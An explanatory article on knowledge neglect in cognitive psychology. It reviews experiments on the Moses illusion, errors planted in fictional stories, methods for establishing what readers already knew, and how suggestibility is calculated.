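# Knowledge neglect: why readers absorb false claims they could have rejected

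## What knowledge neglect is and how experiments measure it

Knowledge neglect is the failure to use a relevant fact stored in one's memory. Psychologists study it mostly in readers. Suppose a student writes on a general-knowledge test that Edison invented the light bulb. Two weeks later she reads a short story in which a character says that Franklin invented it, and she reads on without objecting. When she then retakes the test, she answers "Franklin". Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, observed this reversal even on questions that participants had first answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

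Researchers use the term "knowledge neglect" when people know the right fact but fail to use it, either while reading or while judging whether a statement is true. The psychologist Lisa Fazio, in *Fact or Fake?*, applies it to people who fail to notice a wrong statement as they read it, such as those who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (the ark was Noah's). *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* applies it to people who judge whether a statement is true by its fluency, the felt ease of processing it, instead of by the relevant fact in memory.

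That condition separates knowledge neglect from other common ways of reaching the same wrong answer. Someone who never learned who invented the light bulb, and who picks up "Franklin" from a story, was ignorant and has now learned something false. Someone who once knew about Edison but can no longer produce or recognize the name has forgotten. A reader who gives up Edison after weighing a historian's case for a rival inventor has been open to argument, because she compared what she knew with the evidence and revised it. Planted errors, the false statements that experimenters put into a text, typically come with no supporting argument and take up half a sentence in a story about something else.

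Neglect is hardest to distinguish from forgetting, because a person who answers "Franklin" may still have "Edison" in memory. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, argue that true and false versions of a fact can coexist in memory and compete. On that view, a person can retrieve the false version on one occasion without having forgotten the true one.

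### Having a fact and retrieving it

A student asked "Who invented the light bulb?" only has to search her memory for a name, but when she reads a name in a story, she is following the plot and nothing prompts her to look for another. Fazio argues that people seldom search everything they know for a conflict because most of what they hear and read is true. Marsh and her co-authors add that carefully comparing all incoming information with memory would be too taxing, and that people settle for a match that is good enough.

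If the problem is retrieval, bringing the fact to mind shortly before the story should help. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* reports a test of this idea. In the first experiment, participants studied general-knowledge questions with the correct answers either a few minutes or a week before reading stories that contained misleading statements. Studying just before the stories protected participants against repeating the errors later. Both groups had studied the same material, so timing mattered as well as content, though participants may also have forgotten some of the answers over the week.

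In two further experiments, participants had to retrieve the answers from their own memory, again either a few minutes or a week ahead. This gave no protection, although one would expect it to work at least as well, since a person who has just produced "Edison" can easily recall the name. The researchers suggest that retrieving a fact might even strengthen the learning of related misinformation. Easy access to a fact is therefore not enough by itself to make a reader use it. The result is also a problem for anyone who wants to test readers' knowledge before an experiment.

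### Missing an error, repeating it and believing it

Detection means noticing, while reading, that a statement is false. Adoption means later giving the false statement as an answer or judging it true. The two are partly related. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that when people failed to notice an error in a question, they became more likely to use that error in answering later general-knowledge questions. But many missed errors are never adopted. A reader can fail to notice that "Franklin" is wrong and still write "Edison" the next day, and Marsh and colleagues say only that undetected errors are "sometimes" reproduced.

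Readers also sometimes repeat errors they noticed while reading. In an experiment in *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), having readers check for errors after every sentence reduced their reliance on false statements in stories but did not eliminate it. Dreyer (2013), summarizing that work, notes that readers later repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading. This is a raw rate, and some of those readers might have given the same wrong answers without reading the stories.

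Most of these experiments do not directly measure whether readers believe the false claims they repeat. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, adopt a definition of belief as "a position about the truth value of a proposition", which a person may form quickly and without good grounds. They reserve "knowledge" for memory of facts that are, in principle, true and justified. The student who writes "Franklin" may have taken such a position, or she may have written the first name that came to mind and might correct herself if asked whether she was sure.

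Even specialists sometimes treat adopting an error as believing it. Abendroth and Richter write that participants in the experiment with the two-week gap "considered the inaccurate information to be true", but Fazio and her colleagues report that participants reproduced the errors on a test, which shows adoption but not necessarily belief. Ratings of truth come closer to measuring belief, but a person can find a false statement somewhat more plausible on a second reading and still think it false. Better evidence of belief would come from asking people how confident they are, asking again after a delay, or checking whether they draw conclusions from the false statement.

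### How researchers establish that a reader knew

To demonstrate knowledge neglect, researchers must show that the reader knew the correct fact. They have relied on published norms, a test before the reading, or a test after it, and each method can give misleading results for different reasons.

Norms are tables that give the share of people in an earlier sample who answered each general-knowledge question correctly. Experimenters can use them without extra work and without influencing the participants. But norms describe a group, so they can't show whether a particular reader knew the answer. Suppose 80% of people know a certain fact, and 15% of readers get it wrong after a misleading story. All the readers who got it wrong could come from the 20% who never knew the fact, and then there would be no neglect to explain. Norms also go out of date, and a sample of students in one country may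 not represent readers elsewhere.

A test before reading measures demonstrated knowledge, meaning what a particular person has shown they know. But some correct answers may be lucky guesses. If a reader knows 60 of 100 facts on a pretest with four options per question and guesses at the other 40, she will get about 10 of those right. The experimenter will then count about 70 facts as known, although about one in seven was a guess. Open questions make lucky guesses rarer, and confidence ratings let researchers look separately at the answers people felt sure of.

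Guessing also has limits as an explanation. If real knowledge protected readers completely, the story could influence only the seventh of the "known" facts that readers had guessed, and the effect for known facts would be about a seventh as large as the effect for unknown ones. Fazio and colleagues found the two effects to be equivalent, which guessing could explain only if nearly every correct pretest answer was a lucky guess.

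A harder problem to solve is that the pretest may change how readers respond to the story. The finding that retrieval gave no protection against misinformation, and might help it stick, comes from the same kind of story experiment. Research on eyewitness memory, which tests memory for a particular event rather than general facts, has found a similar effect. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, participants who took a test before reading a synopsis with misleading details later gave those details as answers 34% of the time on average, compared with 23% for participants in the standard procedure. The rate was 33% for a group for whom the researchers emphasized the details instead, which hints that a test may increase these errors by drawing attention to the details it covers. Testing can increase or decrease susceptibility depending on how much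 time passes, so a pretest doesn't necessarily inflate the result. A long gap before the story probably weakens any influence of the pretest, but it also gives readers time to forget some of what they showed they knew.

Testing knowledge after the reading avoids these problems. Participants read first, then the experimenter asks them whose ark it was and analyzes only the items they answer correctly. But the reading may have altered their knowledge. Bottoms and colleagues point out that this procedure probably underestimates how often people miss errors, because undetected errors turn up as answers to later questions.

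For example, suppose a participant knows the facts behind 20 distorted questions and misses the error in 10 of them, a rate of 50%. On the knowledge check, she repeats 2 of the errors she missed. The experimenter concludes that she never knew those 2 facts and drops the questions, even though they are the ones where the error did the most harm. That leaves 8 misses out of 18, or 44%. The experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and count a fact as already known when the participant guessed correctly on the check or learned the answer during the experiment.

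For the same reason, a later test cannot both prove knowledge and measure adoption. If the student writes "Franklin" on it, the answer that shows she adopted the false claim also counts as evidence that she never knew the right one. Studies of adoption therefore need a pretest or norms, though posttests suit studies of detection and truth judgments. Some researchers combine methods. The first experiment in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* used both norms and a posttest, and participants tended to judge repeated statements truer even when they knew better. Agreement between the two methods makes a result somewhat more credible because they err for different reasons.

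### Calculating suggestibility

The story method comes from *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), in which people read short stories containing information about the real world and, after a short delay, took a general-knowledge test. Later experiments commonly use several versions of each critical sentence. A misleading version names Franklin as the inventor of the light bulb, while a neutral version mentions only "the man who invented the light bulb". Many experiments add an accurate version that names Edison. Different readers get different versions of the same sentence, so that the difficult facts do not all end up in one condition.

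Suggestibility is how much more often people give the false answer after reading the error than after reading a text without it:

suggestibility = error rate after the misleading version − error rate after the neutral version

Here "error rate" counts only the wrong answer that appears in the misleading version of the story. It does not include other wrong answers, such as "Tesla," because readers did not get them from the story.

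The following numbers are invented. A group of readers has shown on a pretest that it knows 40 facts. For simplicity, the group gives one answer per fact in each condition.

| Answer on the final test | After the neutral story | After the misleading story |
|---|---:|---:|
| The planted error | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| The correct answer | 34 of 40 (85%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Another answer, or none | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

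The effect is 25% minus 7.5%, or 17.5 percentage points. The story therefore accounts for 7 of the 10 planted errors that readers gave as answers on the test.

The remaining 3 are why experiments need a neutral baseline. Experimenters choose plausible errors, and some people will make a plausible error unaided, either because they guessed the correct answer on the pretest or because they can't recall the right name during the later test. The eyewitness experiment above also found such spontaneous errors, though they were less common than errors after misleading details. Without the baseline, an experimenter would attribute all 10 errors to the story. The size of that mistake depends on the material. If 8 readers instead of 3 had given the error in the neutral condition, the error rate after the misleading story would still be 25%, but the effect would shrink to 5 percentage points.

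The neutral version is the baseline because the accurate version reminds readers of the right answer. Readers of a story that names Edison make fewer errors than usual, so comparing the misleading version with that story would combine the harm of reading the error with the benefit of reading the truth.

Subtracting the baseline removes influences that affect both conditions equally, such as ordinary forgetting between the pretest and the final test, but not influences that act only when the error is present. If a pretest makes people learn misinformation better, they repeat it more often after the misleading story, the baseline stays the same, and the whole difference counts as suggestibility.

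The drop in correct answers can reveal an effect of the misleading story that the rise in errors misses. In the table, correct answers fall by 8 while planted errors rise by 7, so the errors account for all but one of the lost correct answers. A reader who leaves the question blank because "Edison" no longer seems certain has not adopted the error, so the suggestibility score does not count her.

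## The Moses question and why near-miss errors go unnoticed

Readers can miss an error even in a short question they are trying to answer. Erickson and Mattson showed this in 1981 with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people reply "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. They call the question "distorted" because a related but wrong word has replaced the right one, so the question has no correct answer.

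Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. To check their knowledge, the experimenters later asked participants a plain, open version of each question and excluded any items a participant got wrong, as Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) describe in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*. Even so, participants fell for the four distorted questions 52.3% of the time.

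In a second experiment, the researchers turned the questions into statements ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked people to mark them true or false. The rate fell to 26.5%. Moving "Moses" to the front of the sentence may have drawn attention to it, but the presentation also changed. According to Büttner's table of experiments in *Moses and the Ark* (2002), the questions had appeared on a screen for five seconds each, while the statements came in a printed booklet.

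Fazio reports that Duke undergraduates in a later study missed the error in 41% of distorted questions. The researchers counted a question only if the student could later supply the right fact. Her own examples include a question about the Mona Lisa as Michelangelo's work instead of Leonardo's, and one about "To be or not to be" as Macbeth's speech instead of Hamlet's.

### Politeness, careless reading and lost facts

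Experimental evidence counts against the idea that people notice the error and politely overlook it. Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested this idea with two sets of instructions. Under "gist" instructions, participants ignored small errors and answered the question that the experimenter evidently meant. Under "literal" instructions, they had to reply "can't say" whenever a question contained an error. If people spot the error and then suppress it, the literal task should be easier, because it requires no suppression. But Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, report that people were faster and made fewer mistakes on the gist task.

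Speckmann and Unkelbach had some reservations about this test because it assumes that people remember and follow their instructions. They included "can't say" among the four answers to every question, so that reporting an error took no more effort or nerve than choosing "two". Their 98 participants still gave the Moses-type answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They had understood the task, because they chose "can't say" for about 8 of the 20 distorted questions and only 2 of the 20 sound ones. However, test-takers tend to avoid options like "none of the above", which could have inflated the 49% rate somewhat.

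Skipping over the wrong word doesn't seem to explain why readers miss the error. If it did, they would spend less time on "Moses" when they miss the error than when they catch it. Reder and Kusbit had participants reveal each question one word at a time and recorded how long they spent on every word. If anything, participants spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error.

A third explanation is that the reader takes in "Moses" correctly but retrieves too little about the ark to see the conflict. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had some participants study true sentences containing the relevant facts just before the questions. Study made people faster and more accurate overall, but it barely changed how often they fell for distorted questions, which was 31% with study and 35% without, according to Büttner's table.

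A difference in what was measured may explain the apparent conflict with the story experiments described above, in which studying the answers shortly beforehand did protect readers. Those experiments tested whether readers adopted the errors, while Reder and Kusbit tested whether readers noticed them. Recent study may strengthen the memory of "Noah" enough for readers to give that answer on a later test, without helping them notice "Moses" while reading.

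### Partial match

Reder and Kusbit settled on the remaining explanation, partial match: people accept a wrong word because its meaning is close enough to that of the right one. The words "animals", "each kind" and "ark" lead the reader to a stored story. The reader compares the question's terms with that story only until the overlap reaches some threshold. Moses is a biblical figure, so he overlaps enough with Noah to pass, and the answer "two" comes to mind. Richard Nixon overlaps too little, and practically nobody in Erickson and Mattson's third experiment fell for a question about Nixon's ark.

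The theory predicts that the illusion will weaken gradually as the substitute becomes less closely related to the original, and several experiments support this. *Moses beats Adam*, a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) included in Büttner's table, found that people accepted 29% of statements with a closely related name and 16% of those with a more distantly related one.

Close and distant names differ in other ways too, so those comparisons don't establish whether closeness itself causes the errors. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) tested this more directly by creating the association themselves. Participants memorized pairs that joined a word from the sentence's setting to the wrong name, such as "ark–Moses." Acceptance then rose from 30% to 44% for close names and from 17% to 32% for distant ones. Practiced distant names were about as misleading as unpracticed close names.

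Readers are also more likely to miss a wrong word when it suits the situation as a whole. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. Everyone knows that survivors are alive, but a plane crash presumably brings burial to mind so readily that readers do not examine the word "survivors" closely.

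Sound and spelling can also contribute. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked what Louis Armstrong, the jazz musician, said when he first stepped onto the moon, and people usually treated the question as valid. Büttner objects that this is a poor test of sound alone, since "Armstrong" is the right surname. When a substitute resembled the original in both meaning and sound, participants caught only 51% of the errors, against 70% for ordinary Moses questions and 91% for unrelated substitutes. That study did not check what participants knew, so some of the misses may reflect ignorance.

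Kamas and colleagues explain these results with a model of memory as a network of linked concepts. Reading a word activates its concept, and the activation spreads along the links. Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with a well-known story about water, so activation spreads from "Moses" to the ark story along many paths, and readers miss the mismatch. "Nixon" has no such paths, and it also uses up activation that would otherwise have reached the story, which makes the question as a whole fit worse.

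### Better detection or more suspicion

If readers compare only some of the words carefully, drawing their attention to the incorrect word should eliminate the illusion. An experiment in French by Brédart and Modolo (1988) seemed to show that this nearly eliminates it. People accepted only 9.2% of false statements that emphasized the incorrect name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals", but 34.1% when the sentence emphasized some other word.

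Kamas and colleagues noted that Brédart and Modolo had not included matching true statements, such as "It was Noah who took two animals". Without these, researchers can't tell whether people catch more errors because they are better at telling true sentences from false ones (sensitivity) or because they are readier to call any sentence false (bias). A reader who is merely more suspicious will start to reject true sentences too.

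Their own experiments all included sound questions. The table shows how often participants missed an error, how often they wrongly rejected a sound question (a false alarm), and their sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first figure in each cell comes from the condition with the change, and the second comes from the comparison condition.

| What the experimenters changed | Errors missed | False alarms | Sensitivity |
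|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants first studied the fact with "NOAH" in capitals | 24% / 29% | 4% / 3% | 0.896 / 0.888 |
| Participants only looked for errors and did not answer | 38% / 37% | 11% / 5% | 0.827 / 0.792 |
| The question had "MOSES" in capitals | 23% / 36% | 9% / 4% | 0.831 / 0.791 |
| The same, counting only facts that participants knew | 27% / 32% | 6% / 4% | 0.864 / 0.831 |
| An earlier question brought out what is distinctive about Moses | 30% / 42% | 3% / 4% | 0.836 / 0.792 |

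In the first two experiments, the differences in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Printing the wrong word in capitals improved sensitivity, but it also made people more suspicious of every question with a capitalized word, and they still missed about a quarter of the errors. In the experiment in the last row, participants answered a question about something specific to Moses, such as which sea he parted, just before the ark question. They then missed fewer errors without rejecting more sound questions. A question about something Moses and Noah share, such as which religions study the story, did not have this benefit.

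Kamas and colleagues conclude that people match features of meaning rather than whole words. In their view, capital letters make everything about Moses more prominent, including what he shares with Noah, whereas the question about the sea brings out a difference. This idea fits the network model well, but the results support it less firmly than the paper suggests. Sensitivity rose by 0.03 to 0.04 with capitals in the question and by 0.04 with the question about the sea. The last experiment differs in that suspicion did not reliably rise, but with 43 participants it could have missed a modest increase.

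Matching this loosely has advantages. Kamas and colleagues give the example of S., a mnemonist studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria. S. remembered things so exactly that he had trouble recognizing faces, because expressions keep changing. Marsh and Yang, in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, add that everyday speech is full of small errors, so a listener who stopped at each one would struggle to follow a conversation.

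Hinze and colleagues (2014) found that people tolerate errors less as the errors become more blatant. This helps explain which planted errors readers miss in longer texts. Franklin is a plausible inventor of the light bulb because he was a famous American who experimented with electricity, whereas most readers would question a story that credited Napoleon. An error close to the truth is harder to catch, even for a reader who knows the fact, though experts on the subject fall for the illusion less often.

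### Unlimited time and cash rewards

The illusion remains strong in recent replications with larger samples. Beucler and colleagues gave 100 American participants 20 questions, half of them distorted. Participants first answered within five seconds while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, then answered again with no time limit. They correctly called 20.4% of the distorted questions unanswerable on the first attempt and only 35.9% on the second, although they answered 92% of the undistorted questions correctly when they had unlimited time. In a second experiment, with a tighter deadline and a harder pattern for the first attempt, participants caught 34.4% of the distorted questions on the second attempt.

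People who gave a wrong first answer to a distorted question were also less confident, averaging 72.1% compared with 90.3% for correct answers to sound questions. Beucler and colleagues take this as a sign that people sense the conflict even when they fail to act on it, a possibility that research on validation has examined in detail. The researchers ran no knowledge check of their own, so some of the doubt may have come from facts that participants only half knew, although the high scores on sound questions suggest there were few of these.

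Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss these errors because they don't care enough to catch them. In two experiments with 613 students, they paid some participants 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one, while answering "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a student could earn up to €12 on top of a €4 fee.

| Payment per answer | Moses-type answers, of 20 | Errors caught, of 20 | "Don't know", of 20 |
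|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 |

When people were paid, they gave roughly one fewer Moses-type answer each. This reduction was statistically reliable in the first experiment and in the two combined, but not in the second alone. Much of the improvement came from people declining to answer, and the number of correct answers did not reliably increase. Like the capital letters, the payments made people more cautious but did little to help them see the error, so laziness can explain only a small part of the illusion.

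### How a missed error affects later answers

People who answer "two" to the Moses question give the right number but miss the error. Bottoms and colleagues found that missed errors tend to resurface as answers on a later test, even when people knew the right fact beforehand. Someone who could have named Noah may therefore later answer "Moses" after reading a single question that assumed Moses took the animals onto the ark.

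Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment that measured such an effect. Participants saw a question with Moses, with Noah, or with neither name ("How many animals of each kind were taken on the Ark?"). When the experimenters later asked who took the animals, people gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time after the distorted version, 2.7% after the correct one and 3.3% after the neutral one. The experimenters assigned the versions at random, so differences in prior knowledge cannot account for the gap. For the questions that fooled people most, the gap was wider, with 21.5% giving the wrong name after the distorted version and 4.6% after the neutral one.

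Bottoms and colleagues pointed out that a knowledge check given after the distorted questions discards some facts that people knew until the experiment misled them. The gap between 13.8% and 3.3% suggests that the check wrongly removes about 10 of every 100 known facts. If it did so among the Duke students, and they had missed the error in all 10, their true rate would be about 47% rather than 41%.

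The same problem affects the knowledge check in one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, but there it strengthens their case. Excluding the facts that people failed to produce lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%. Some of that drop probably came from facts whose recall the distorted questions had disrupted, so ignorance probably explains even less than those two percentage points.

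Laboratory rates of missed errors may also be too low for another reason. Bottoms and colleagues found that people caught errors more often when a larger share of the questions contained them. Speckmann and Unkelbach distorted half the questions in their experiments, as did Beucler and colleagues, and participants knew to expect some distortions. Readers of an ordinary article meet far fewer errors and usually have no warning, so they would probably miss a larger share.

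## Story experiments in which readers repeat errors they could have corrected

People answering the Moses question must respond to the sentence that contains the error, whereas readers of fiction encounter the error as a detail in a story about something else and aren't asked about it until later. Marsh and colleagues studied the second situation in the three experiments of *Learning Facts From Fiction*, and most later work on errors planted in stories follows their procedure.

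Participants read several short stories with realistic settings. Each original story referred to six real facts, according to *Facts from Fiction*, a master's thesis by Houts (2021) that adapted the same materials. Depending on the version, a narrator might call the Pacific the largest ocean in the world, call the Atlantic the largest, or mention the largest ocean without naming it. Participants then worked on an unrelated visual puzzle before the general-knowledge test, so that the sentences were no longer fresh in their minds.

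Reading a claim in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer, whether the claim was true or false and whether the correct answer was obscure or fairly well known. Reading the stories repeatedly made the effect larger.

In a later experiment that reused two of these stories, 72 undergraduates read 24 critical statements, eight in each of three versions. They then answered 52 questions, 28 of which were unrelated to the stories. The experimenters told them to leave a question blank rather than guess if they did not know the answer.

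| Version in the story | Gave the planted error | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| Accurate | 3.5% | 51.4% |

Suggestibility was 31.9 percentage points, a large effect for a passing remark, but correct answers fell by only 9.4 points. On net, about seven in ten of the extra errors replaced blanks or other wrong answers. Most of those readers probably didn't know the fact and took the answer from the story. The other three in ten look like knowledge neglect, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test what participants knew beforehand.

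### The feeling of having known it all along

The 2003 experiments showed that researchers cannot determine what readers knew before the stories by asking them after the test. Participants were aware that they were using the stories to answer questions. Yet reading a fact in a story made them more likely to say they had known it before the experiment, even when the "fact" was a false answer that people rarely gave without having read it.

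A reader can remember the remark about the Atlantic and also have the impression that it agreed with what she already thought. Marsh and Yang point out that people often forget where they learned something, and often fail to use this information even when they remember it. They describe a study in which students suggested ways to improve their university and returned a week later. Students who had to say where each idea came from seldom claimed other people's ideas as their own. Students who only had to produce new ideas did this much more often. A general-knowledge test resembles the second task because people have to give an answer but don't have to say where they learned it.

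*The Illusory-Knowledge Effect* (Begg, Robertson and colleagues, 1996) examined the same confusion in six experiments with nearly 1,000 people. Participants studied factual statements and then took a general-knowledge test. Some were told to write only the answers they could have given without studying, but they wrote about 20% too many. Begg and colleagues were cautious about this result because a comparison group with "learned-it" instructions made it harder to interpret. The participants may also have known more than the researchers assumed. False statements help to rule that out, since nobody can have properly known them beforehand. In *The Effects of Recent Exposure on General-knowledge Estimation*, recent exposure led people to claim earlier knowledge of both true and false statements.

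Repetition alone can make people feel they already knew a claim. *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes four experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach, each with just under 200 participants. Participants saw 25 trivia statements, then judged those and 25 new ones. When the statements were true, such as one that koalas' pouches open to the rear, participants more often said they had already known the repeated ones. In an experiment with false statements, such as one that golf was originally called "mintonette", participants were asked whether they had known the statements were false, and they said yes slightly more often for the repeated ones. In another experiment with false statements, participants were asked whether they had known the information, and they again said yes more often for the repeated ones.

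Repetition made some people say they had always known a falsehood was false, and others say they had always known it as a fact. It seems to make a statement feel long familiar, and people then interpret that feeling to suit the question. When two of the experiments asked participants where they had learned what they claimed to know, very few chose the option "I did not know that after all." These experiments used standalone statements rather than stories, but the illusion matches what the story readers reported in 2003.

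### A test two weeks before the story

In the experiment with Franklin and the light bulb, Fazio and colleagues therefore tested participants' knowledge two weeks before they read the stories. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, so the researchers could sort the planted errors by whether each reader had known the right answer and how sure she had been.

The stories misled readers as much about facts they already knew as about facts they didn't know. In an article republished on the website Brewminate, Fazio writes that readers were "equally likely" to pick up false information whether or not it contradicted what they knew. The paper concludes that prior knowledge "offered no protection".

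The paper reports that the effect was as large for known facts overall as for unknown ones. For the answers people were surest of, it reports only that the effect was still there, so those answers may have been somewhat harder to dislodge, as most people would expect of a name like Edison's.

### Obliging answers and lucky guesses

Perhaps participants wrote "Franklin" because they thought the test was about the stories and wanted to give the answer the experimenter was after. This is possible because participants in the 2003 experiments knew they were using the stories. The pretest may even encourage this assumption, because participants answer a question, read a text that bears on it, and then get the question again, as in a lesson with a retest. Someone who dimly remembered the earlier question could take the story for a correction.

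Several findings count against this as a full explanation. A participant who was certain about Edison would have to give an answer she believed was wrong on a general knowledge test, and wanting to look good should discourage that. Begg and colleagues explicitly told participants to leave out what they had just learned, but participants still wrote too many answers. Readers also keep repeating some planted errors after experimenters warn them that the stories contain mistakes.

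In the 2003 experiments, story reading still influenced answers after a week. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the influence was strongest for questions that participants had already answered in the first session, so some may have been repeating their own earlier answers rather than the story. Paying readers for correct answers would better distinguish misled participants from those who were just being obliging. Obligingness probably explains some of the errors, but it seems unlikely to explain most of those that replaced a confident answer.

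Lucky guesses on the pretest are less of a worry. Nearly all the correct answers would have to be guesses to explain the equal effects, and people do not usually give guesses their highest confidence rating.

### What "no protection" can mean

The claim that knowledge gave no protection rests on finding no difference, and small experiments often miss differences that exist. Suppose 50 readers each see eight known and eight unknown facts in the misleading version, and another eight of each in the neutral version. For both kinds of fact, they give the planted error 25% of the time after the misleading version and 5% after the neutral one. The effect is then 20 points for each kind, and the difference between the two effects has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points from chance alone. A measured difference of zero would therefore be compatible with knowledge having cut a 20-point effect by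 a third. Four times as many readers would halve the margin. Looking only at the answers people gave with the highest confidence would widen it again, because there are fewer of them.

An experiment of that size could still rule out complete immunity among readers who know the facts, and it would make strong protection unlikely, but it could not distinguish slight protection from none.

Testing more readers would not solve another problem, which is that the experiments did not assign knowledge at random. Readers mostly know the easier facts, about subjects they have met many times, and new statements about familiar subjects are usually easier to remember. A reader who knows some early American history can connect "Franklin" with other things she knows, but she may forget an unfamiliar name in a remark about an obscure treaty within minutes. Knowledge could therefore have helped readers reject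 some errors while also helping them remember the errors they didn't reject. These two effects would cancel out in the final score, making it appear that knowledge had no effect.

Experimenters have to control when or whether readers get the knowledge to separate them. The experiment on recent study partly did this, and its result suggests that knowledge can protect readers when it is fresh enough. The two-week experiment relied on knowledge that people had picked up earlier and had not thought about lately, which is the kind readers mostly bring to a text.

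Even when reading a story's errors leads to an equal increase in wrong answers about facts readers knew and facts they didn't, readers lose more correct answers on the facts they knew. This is because the planted error tends to replace the right answer when a reader knew the fact. If she didn't know it, the error tends to replace a blank or another mistake, which leaves her score unchanged.

### Whether fiction is a special case

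All these participants knew that they were reading stories, and people generally keep fiction and fact apart, as Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory of Fictional Information*. Simply mixing up the two may therefore not explain the participants' errors. Gander, Szita and colleagues define fictional information as information that the person remembering it considers separate from the real world, so that its truth about the world does not matter. But a novel usually contains both fictional and factual information, such as a real president alongside invented characters, and in their account each piece can have its own status in memory.

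This makes the readers' mistake look less foolish. They treat the remark about the largest ocean as something the writer took from the real world, even though they don't believe in the narrator or his voyage. Such remarks are normally correct in a realistic story, but the experimenters had deliberately made this one false.

Memories of fact and fiction also seem much alike. Gander and colleagues cite studies that gave people similar stories labeled as fact or as fiction and found little or no difference in how clearly or vividly people remembered them. Strange and Leung (1999) found that a story was equally persuasive under either label. If the memories don't differ much, a person answering a quiz question needs some other way to tell that "Franklin" came from a short story, such as remembering reading it.

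Readers may also miss more errors when they feel they have entered the world of a story, which psychologists call "transportation", because they may have less access to what they know. But they are also busy connecting characters and events, so they may take in fewer incidental details, and errors they don't remember can't mislead them on a test. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh tested these possibilities in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015). They put the same sort of misleading references into either a coherent story or a list of sentences, and matched the two on several dimensions.

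Readers rated the story as more engaging, but in both experiments the list misled them more. The researchers then had readers fill in missing letters, a task that draws attention to individual words. This made them more suggestible when they read the story but made no difference for the list, presumably because people already read a list one item at a time.

These results mean that readers repeat a planted error only if they fail to reject it and also remember it. Paying more attention to single words helped readers remember errors but apparently did little to help reject them. If people seldom repeat a text's errors, they may have forgotten the errors rather than noticed them. The comparison concerns the form of the text, not the label "fiction". A dull list of false statements in a reference book might mislead readers more than an exciting novel with the same mistakes, provided they read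 the list.

### Odd settings, unreliable narrators and films

Readers become more careful when a story is plainly not set in our world. Rapp and colleagues (2014) put true and false statements into fantasy and science fiction, and people used the false ones less than when the setting was realistic. The researchers suggested that a strange setting leads readers to evaluate what they read and to keep better track of where it came from. That fits the account by Gander and colleagues, in which people tell fact from fiction partly by reasoning about content. For example, remembering a dragon is a good clue that the source was fiction. Suggestibility also depends on memory, and readers may have remembered fewer remarks about geography because they were paying attention to the fantastical events.

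Readers repeat somewhat fewer errors when the narrator seems unreliable. The experiment with 72 undergraduates had two versions of each narrator, one serious with an excellent memory, the other forgetful and irresponsible. After a misleading statement, participants gave the planted error 40.6% of the time if the narrator was reliable and 32.3% if he was not. The lower figure is still far above the 4.6% in the neutral condition. Participants evidently still relied on a narrator for much of their geography even after he told them that he had barely paid attention in school.

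Houts tried a different way of discrediting the narrator. In some stories, two blatant falsehoods, such as the Pilgrims arriving on the Titanic, came before the critical statement. These falsehoods made a difference only when the critical statement was true. Readers then learned less from it, giving fewer correct answers than readers whose narrator had been truthful until then. The earlier falsehoods did not reliably protect readers against a false critical statement. This resembles the trade-off in the Moses experiments, where some changes made people suspicious of sound questions too. The evidence comes from a single thesis, and the result differs from that of the experiment with the forgetful narrator, perhaps because that narrator's faults ran through the whole story.

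The type of claim also matters. Prentice and colleagues (1997) found that readers came to accept statements such as "mental illness is contagious" after reading them in fiction, but *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that conspiracist fiction did not persuade the people exposed to it. A conspiracy is usually central to a plot that the audience knows is made up, whereas people have less reason to suppose that anyone invented a background detail, such as a false remark about an ocean. Nobody has shown that this explains the different results, but it would fit with how readers sort the contents of a novel.

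Teachers commonly use fiction to convey course content, and both laboratory experiments and classroom demonstrations show benefits, according to a review by Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012). But the same works often contain inaccuracies. A historical film can teach a student a correct date and a wrong one, much as the accurate and misleading versions of the ocean sentence each made readers more likely to give the answer it contained. If the results for planted errors in stories carry over to film, a student who has already studied the period may be no better at telling the two apart.

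Fiction can influence more than quiz answers. *Imagine this*, a May 2026 paper that Duke University lists among Marsh's publications, reports that people use memories of fiction when they imagine situations they have never experienced. Someone who has never been in a courtroom, for example, may have few other memories to draw on.

### Conclusions drawn from planted errors

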